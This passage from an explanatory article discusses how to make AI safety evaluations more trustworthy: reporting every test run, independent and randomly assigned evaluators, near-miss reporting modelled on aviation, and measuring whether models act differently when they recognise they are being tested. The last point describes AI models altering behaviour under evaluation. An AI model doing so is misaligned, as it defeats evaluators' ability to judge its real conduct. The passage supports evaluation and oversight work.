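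| Let an outsider set the baseline | Roughly, for cyberattacks | Data on biological attacks |
| Assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund | On a small scale | Enough qualified evaluators |
| Measure how test recognition changes behaviour | In part | Access to the inside of the model |
| Backtest estimates of catastrophic harm | No | Catastrophes or well-recorded near misses |
| Compare with matched controls | Rarely | Similar people and companies that AI has not affected |

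Reporting every run would be the easiest improvement. In the simulated cyberattack example, a developer that had to report all 50 attempts would have about a 0.5 percent chance of showing no successes, compared with an 88 percent chance of having a batch without any if it could choose which batch to publish.

Companies could also give up the right to veto reviews, while keeping a limited right to remove trade secrets. METR already tells readers when redactions affect its findings. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research, and report a warning from their workshop that no organisation should both audit a developer and provide services to it. But random assignment can do little if only a few organisations have the skill to do evaluations. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, and covered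 one company and one kind of risk.

Researchers can in principle measure how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. They have altered a model's internals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. With a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the internals can do this, so outside evaluators would need the developer's permission, as they do for other checks.

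Backtesting will remain impossible for catastrophes, but regulators could start collecting near misses. Participants in Jackson's workshop pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. They thought AI companies would need similar legal protection before they reported dangerous incidents. A record of near misses would give analysts something to compare their estimates with, as it has for reactors.
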